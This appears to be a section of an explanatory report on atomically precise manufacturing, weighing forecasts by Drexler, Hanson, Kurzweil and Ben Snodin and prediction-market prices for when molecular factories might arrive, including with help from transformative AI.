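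Open Philanthropy's 2015 review reached no conclusion on whether faster progress towards APM would be good. It considered funding feasibility research, policy studies or development of the technology itself. Richard Jones estimated that $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the field. The review noted that policy studies might have little influence until scientists agreed on whether APM was possible. Drexler knew of no technical safety research programme for APM like those that already existed for AI.

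In its profile *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours is also unsure whether the technology would be good or bad. It recommends more research on how to reduce the risks, but considers pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI more pressing.

Some people want to speed up development so that responsible groups have the technology first. In the 2008 survey, some participants favored crash programs for technologies such as nanotechnology and AI, while others wanted to avoid funding them.

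Snodin opposes speeding up the field for now. The effects could be very good or very bad, and waiting would give people time to learn more. Faster progress could also be hard to reverse, because it would attract more money and researchers. Even public discussion could have this effect, especially if it emphasised military uses. He proposed that two or three people spend at least half their time studying the subject and watching for signs of faster progress.

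Monitoring takes few resources and makes sense while experiments remain as limited as they are today. It will work only if observers know what to look for and governments can act quickly on what they find. Snodin suggests that researchers who suddenly stopped publishing might be a sign of a secret programme. But CBN already keeps some of its data private for commercial reasons, so silence could be hard to interpret. A technical milestone would be a clearer sign, such as a tool that reloads itself or a molecular machine that makes working parts for its successor.

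## What forecasts say about when it will arrive

*Engines of Creation* is vague about when molecular assemblers will arrive, though readers often summarize it loosely as predicting them within about 30 years, which would have meant 2016. In an early passage, Drexler wrote that "the greatest technological breakthrough in history is still to come", without saying when. A later passage, about medicine, follows an imaginary 30-year-old through the next few decades and tentatively puts rejuvenation in the 2040s or 2050s. Still, few readers in 1986 would have expected the mechanical placement of a pair of carbon atoms to take until 2026.

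Drexler soon became wary of predicting dates. In *Unbounding the Future* (1991), he and his co-authors called the timetable "unpredictable" because it would depend on how people chose to spend their time and money. The book also quotes Patrick Arnett of IBM, who expected shrinking transistors to reach the atomic scale around 2020. By then, some layers in a transistor were only a few atoms thick, but the smallest patterned features were still several nanometres wide, and chip makers were not positioning atoms one by one.

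Other forecasts were bolder. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected that molecular factories would make almost any product from cheap raw materials in the 2020s. Three years of that decade remain, and the longest carbon chain built so far by mechanosynthesis on silicon has four atoms. The science broadcaster James Burke gave a later date, according to a Foresight Institute article. He predicted that factories able to copy themselves and almost anything else would be widespread by 2042.

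The *Technology Roadmap for Productive Nanosystems*, which the Foresight Institute and the research organisation Battelle published in 2007, focused on the order of the steps. Almost two decades later, researchers are still working on the early ones.

In *My Critique Of Drexler* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson accepted that physics allows molecular manufacturing but saw no argument that it would arrive soon or suddenly. He guessed that the field had come 10 to 30 percent of the way in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, with no noticeable acceleration. From this he estimated that it had one to three centuries to go, though at a constant pace his percentages imply 63 to 243 more years. He warned against confusing "a clear vision with a short distance". One reader replied that a wait of centuries made sense if people did all the work, but not if machine intelligence took over much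 of it.

In January 2015, in his most recent dated statement, Drexler told Open Philanthropy that he did not expect molecular factories within ten years, and none has been built. He thought a well-organised effort might build them in that time. Chris Phoenix also thought a decade might be enough, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. According to Open Philanthropy, the other three experts it interviewed expected a longer wait. Nobody made the investment, so it is still unknown whether a decade would have been enough.

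### Why the early dates were wrong

Richard Jones told Open Philanthropy that progress had been slow mainly because the science is hard. Drexler blamed a lack of agreement about whether the technology was feasible and how to develop it.

The history of both routes supports Jones. On the scanning-probe route, 37 years passed between the IBM logo and the carbon experiments, and Philip Moriarty's team had to give up on diamond. On the biomolecular route, thousands of well-funded researchers studied proteins for medical reasons, yet design still took forty years, by Drexler's count in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*. AlphaFold needed a large archive of measured structures and computers that did not exist in 1986. With more money, researchers could have built the archive sooner, but probably not decades sooner.

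Slow progress doesn't show whether the goal is impossible or merely difficult. In an online discussion, a physicist whose doctorate involved scanning tunneling microscopes argued that atoms come off a supply in clusters of unpredictable size, and that a ratchet meant to release them one at a time would sometimes run backwards. Another commenter answered that the ratchet only needs to use more energy per step. If each step releases 20 times the thermal energy kT, the chance of it running backwards is exp(−20), or about two in a billion. A ratchet that took a million steps a second would then run backwards about once every eight minutes. At 35 times kT, it would do so about once in 50 years.

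This solves the ratchet problem but not the cluster problem. The second commenter also imagined an early ironworker who, after years of hammering lumpy iron, concludes that nobody will ever make a gear from it. Someone attempting something impossible would report many of the same failures as the ironworker. Forty years of slow progress are therefore good evidence that molecular manufacturing won't arrive soon, but much weaker evidence that it can't be done.

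A lack of early products also held the field back, since a few carbon atoms on a cold silicon chip have no obvious buyer. Investors might have to wait ten to twenty years for a return, and could then lose much of it to competitors, because customers could use the first general-purpose assemblers to make better ones. Protein design had an advantage because a protein that binds a target may be useful as a medicine long before anyone can use it as a machine part.

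The appeal of materials research is a weaker explanation for the slow progress. The US government budgeted more than $1.5 billion for its nanotechnology initiative in 2015, while the Foresight Institute's total income in 2013 was $814,135. In a later edition of his book, Drexler recalls that leaders in government and industry were projecting a trillion-dollar market within ten years, which must have made molecular factories look like a distraction. But the initiative began only in 2001, so it can't explain why progress was slow before then. And without the initiative, much of its budget would have gone to other science rather than to molecular manufacturing.

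Some supporters think Drexler's timetable assumed a government that could run something like the Manhattan Project, an ability they think the United States lost after about 1969. A rival country with the same ambition might have restored it, but none appeared. A crash programme would probably have helped the scanning-probe route, where a small company has achieved a lot with a clever change to the microscope. It is harder to see how such a programme could have helped protein design in 1990. Molecular manufacturing also still lacks a proven set of reactions, whereas the Manhattan Project started with a known nuclear reaction.

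Difficulty and the lack of early products probably explain most of the delay in molecular manufacturing, and each made the other worse. Investors may fund hard research if partial success is profitable, and easy research can advance even without profits. AI could change both conditions by making research more productive and cheaper, so past progress is a poor guide to the pace once AI does most of the intellectual work.

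### Snodin's estimate

Ben Snodin's 2022 forecast is still the most detailed one available to the public. He called his numbers very rough and unstable but explained how they fit together, so readers can replace the parts they disagree with.

He started with feasibility, meaning whether a sufficiently advanced civilisation could build the technology at all, whatever the cost. Core APM exists in nature, so it is feasible. He gave complex APM about a 50 percent chance of being possible, because there might be no way to arrange the limited range of atoms into the parts it needs. If complex APM is possible, he gave consequential APM a 10 to 50 percent chance, or 5 to 25 percent overall, because the machinery might be too unreliable or too expensive to maintain. He guessed 20 to 70 percent for advanced nanotechnology, which also includes softer machines.

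Snodin counted the lack of a refutation of *Nanosystems* as some evidence for feasibility. A commenter on his essay thought this evidence was weak because publishing a rebuttal of Drexler's designs would not help a scientist's own research or career. Snodin agreed that scientists have little incentive to write rebuttals but still gave the lack of good ones some weight.

His median arrival date of about 2110 assumes that advanced nanotechnology is possible. If there is a 50 percent chance that it is possible, the overall chance that it arrives by 2110 is only 25 percent. If the chance that it is possible is below 50 percent, there is no year by which it is more likely than not to have arrived.

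Reaching the median date of 2110 would also require much faster progress than in the past. Snodin guessed that the field had come perhaps 10 percent of the way in 35 years. At that pace the rest would take 315 years, so finishing in 2110 would mean going about 3.6 times as fast. He thought AI might speed up the work, and that a serious field or a well-funded private project might emerge. In 2022 he estimated relevant funding at $10 million to $100 million a year, mostly for scanning-probe work at the companies Zyvex and Canadian Bank Note.

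Snodin gave a 1 to 2 percent chance that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2040 without transformative AI coming first. The commenter who doubted that the lack of rebuttals was good evidence put the chance below 1 in 10,000, because a small number of researchers would have to make several breakthroughs in a row. Snodin agreed that the field was not on track for this.

For the case where transformative AI comes first, he multiplied three guesses:

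16% × 50% × 40% = 3.2%

The first is the chance of transformative AI by 2040, the second is the chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible, and the third is the chance that, if feasible, it arrives after the AI but before 2040. The two cases add up to the 4 to 5 percent that 80,000 Hours quotes in its profile of the technology.

The 16 percent now looks much too low, because AI models can already run protein-design projects without human help and plan AI experiments more efficiently than human experts. The table uses higher figures in place of the 16 percent and keeps the 40 percent.

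| Chance of transformative AI by 2040 | If 20% feasible | If 50% feasible | If 70% feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 1.3% | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 4% | 10% | 14% |
| 80% | 6.4% | 16% | 22% |
| 95% | 7.6% | 19% | 27% |

If the chance of advanced AI is 80 percent, the total probability rises from about 3 percent to 16 percent. The case without AI then has only a 20 percent chance and adds very little to the total, so it hardly matters whether the estimate for that case is 1 to 2 percent or 1 in 10,000.

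### How much time AI would have

Most of the remaining disagreement is about the 40 percent. People who expect AI to develop nanotechnology within a year of becoming superintelligent would raise it to nearly 100 percent for any AI that arrived well before 2040. People who think experiments would take decades even with AI's help would lower it to a few percent. With an 80 percent chance of AI and a 50 percent chance that nanotechnology is feasible, the overall estimate ranges from about 2 percent to nearly 40 percent.

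The figure also depends on when the AI arrives. Suppose advanced nanotechnology is feasible and, once transformative AI exists, has the same chance of arriving in each following year. If the median delay is h years, the chance that it arrives within t years is

1 − 2<sup>−t/h</sup>

| Median delay after AI (h) | AI arrives in 2038 | AI arrives in 2035 | AI arrives in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 75% | 97% | over 99% |
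| 5 years | 24% | 50% | 81% |
| 20 years | 7% | 16% | 34% |
| 50 years | 3% | 7% | 15% |

Snodin's 40 percent is near the middle of this table. If he was imagining AI arriving about five years before 2040, his estimate corresponds to a median delay of just under seven years.

The first and third numbers in his calculation should therefore rise or fall together. Someone who gives transformative AI an 80 percent chance by 2040 usually expects it earlier than someone who says 16 percent, and so leaves more time for nanotechnology to follow. With ten years left instead of five and the same median delay, the 40 percent becomes 64 percent, which raises the final answer from 16 percent to about 26 percent.

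The formula overestimates the chance of nanotechnology when little time is left, because it assumes nanotechnology could arrive the day after the AI. If the longest chain of dependent experiments took two and a half years, AI that arrived in 2038 would be too late to produce nanotechnology by 2040.

Molecular manufacturing could also be delayed for non-technical reasons. Governments might ban the research or restrict it to a few slow, supervised projects. Companies might find that ordinary robots meet their needs well enough. The third number should reflect these possibilities too, and they give even people who are confident in AI's abilities a reason to keep it below 100 percent.

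### Prediction platforms

Online forecasters have been more optimistic than Snodin. In December 2024, the forecast from 19 people on Metaculus' *Will molecular nanotechnology have been proven feasible by the following years?* was 24.2 percent for 2030, 56.2 percent for 2040 and 77 percent for 2050. The question is about proof, which could come long before a useful factory. But only a feasible technology can be proven feasible, so the 2050 forecast implies at least a 77 percent chance that molecular nanotechnology is feasible. That is above the top of Snodin's range, though the forecasters may have had something easier in mind, such as artificial core APM.

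Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, has six markets based on Snodin's three grades of APM: core, complex and consequential. Each grade has one market for development before 2030 and another with a 2040 deadline. The 2030 market for core APM is *Will atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2030?* The table shows the latest available price for each market, with the number of traders and the date.

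| Grade | Before 2030 | Before 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Core APM | 14% (16 traders, November 2025) | 59% (3 traders, March 2025) |
| Complex APM | 15% (8 traders, July 2025) | 41% (13 traders, May 2026) |
| Consequential APM | 13% (15 traders, May 2026) | 45% (19 traders, April 2025) |

The 2030 prices, 14 percent for core APM and 13 percent for consequential APM, are hard to reconcile. Core APM could be one molecular machine that makes one useful product, while consequential APM is a whole factory that is cheap and versatile, so the factory's chance should have been far below 13 percent.

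The detailed criteria explain a little of this. For core APM, fewer than one atom in a million may be out of place, and at least 99.99 percent of attempts to form a bond must succeed. The consequential market requires only 99.9 percent of atoms to match the design, so a less precise factory could qualify there but fail as core APM. Few traders were probably thinking of such a factory.

Present results also fall far short of the core requirement. The steps in CBN's carbon build worked between 84 and 97 percent of the time. A team using CBN's statistical method would need about 37,000 consecutive successes to show a 99.99 percent success rate.

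The 2040 prices contain a clearer mistake. A consequential system would almost certainly meet the conditions for complex APM, which require only about a thirtieth of the output per kilogram of machinery, yet consequential APM had the higher price. The two prices are a year apart, but if someone could have traded at both, a bet for complex APM at 41 and a bet against consequential APM at 55 would have cost 96 in total and paid at least 100 whatever happened. The profit would have been about 4 percent, in play money, after about 14 years. With so little reward for correcting errors, these prices may stay wrong for a long time.

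Manifold reports that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. That record comes from questions that have already closed, so it can't include any that run until 2040.

One trader argued against complex APM arriving by 2040, saying that the chip maker TSMC has spent huge sums in this direction for decades and would have found any easy way forward. The trader added that extending the trend in chip sizes doesn't get close by 2040. This is a fair warning about how expensive small features are. But chip makers mostly improve ways of patterning whole surfaces, so their spending is weak evidence of how hard it is to build with guided reactions.

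Two other markets are about assemblers. Manifold's *Will a complex nanoscale self-replicating assembler be developed before 2040?* stood at 53 percent in February 2026 and had 36 traders, the most of any of these markets. Its conditions are easier to meet than the title suggests. The assembler must copy itself within 72 hours with at least 99 percent accuracy, but it needs only 1,000 atoms other than hydrogen, about as many as a protein of 130 amino acids. One commenter asked why existing experiments with self-copying RNA would not already qualify. The market could therefore resolve yes because of an advance in biochemistry, even if a molecular factory were still far off.

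A Manifold prediction market with 14 traders implied a 32 percent chance in June 2026 that a general assembler "as imagined by Eric Drexler" would be built before 2035, according to the listing site Accrue. Traders may disagree about what would count, since Drexler says that atomically precise manufacturing (APM) doesn't include a universal assembler.

The market closest to the dispute about Snodin's third number is Manifold's *After a superintelligent AI is created, how long will it take* for the first Drexler-style assembler to appear. It counts an AI as superintelligent once it matches or beats the best humans at every cognitive task, which is a lower bar than far exceeding them. In February 2026 it had ten traders and these prices:

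| Delay after superintelligent AI | Price |
|---|---|
| Up to a week | 4% |
| 8 to 180 days | 4.5% |
| 181 to 365 days | 51% |
| 366 to 730 days | 9% |
| More than two years | 30% |
| Other, including physically impossible | 1.5% |

An earlier copy of the Manifold page shows the same prices in April 2025. The jump at day 181 looks more like a large bet by one or two people than a considered forecast. In the last row, these traders gave at most a 1.5 percent chance that an assembler was impossible or would arrive before the AI, while Snodin thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that even his broader category was impossible.

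That difference explains much of the gap between the Manifold and Snodin forecasts. The Manifold prices imply a 68.5 percent chance of an assembler within two years of the AI. Multiplying that by an 80 percent chance that the AI arrives at least two years before 2040 gives about 55 percent by 2040. Snodin's method uses the same 80 percent but gives 16 percent, because he assigns much higher probabilities to the technology being impossible and to a longer delay after the AI arrives. The markets add little evidence on either point, since a few people set the prices and had almost nothing to lose.

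### Which warning signs have appeared

Snodin expected slow, visible progress but thought he could be wrong in three main ways: the technical work could turn out to be much easier than it looked, AI could greatly speed up the relevant fields without being transformative, or transformative AI could speed up everything. Of the ways the technical work could prove easier, he thought surprisingly fast progress on the scanning-probe route was the most likely.

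In 2022, Snodin wrote that the ability to move atoms with microscopes had not improved much since 1989. CBN's results with carbon and silicon are a real change in what the microscopes can do, though the structures it has built are still tiny.

The second sign has clearly appeared in protein design, where researchers now need to test far fewer designs. In microscopy it is only starting to appear, because AI has not yet made the work much faster.

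Other signs are still missing. Snodin described positional assembly by large protein structures as perhaps the first step on the biomolecular route, and nobody has demonstrated it. He also expected a field on its way to advanced nanotechnology to look something like AI in 2022, with well-known companies and a lot of university research, but only a few groups work on molecular manufacturing.

The signs so far should raise the estimates, but perhaps not by much. Suppose results like CBN's were three times as likely if advanced nanotechnology arrives by 2040 without transformative AI as they would be if it doesn't. An estimate of 1.5 percent would then rise to about 4.4 percent. The results in protein design matter more for the case where AI comes first, because they show that AI can remove an obstacle that had lasted for decades.

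Snodin also noted that if the technology arrives within 20 years, progress must have been surprisingly fast, so there would probably be less warning than in a typical future. Open Philanthropy reports that one of its experts, Adam Marblestone, recommended reassessing the science and the risks periodically. Checking every five years would be enough for a technology on course for 2110, but if AI could finish the work in three years, an observer on that schedule might miss the whole process.
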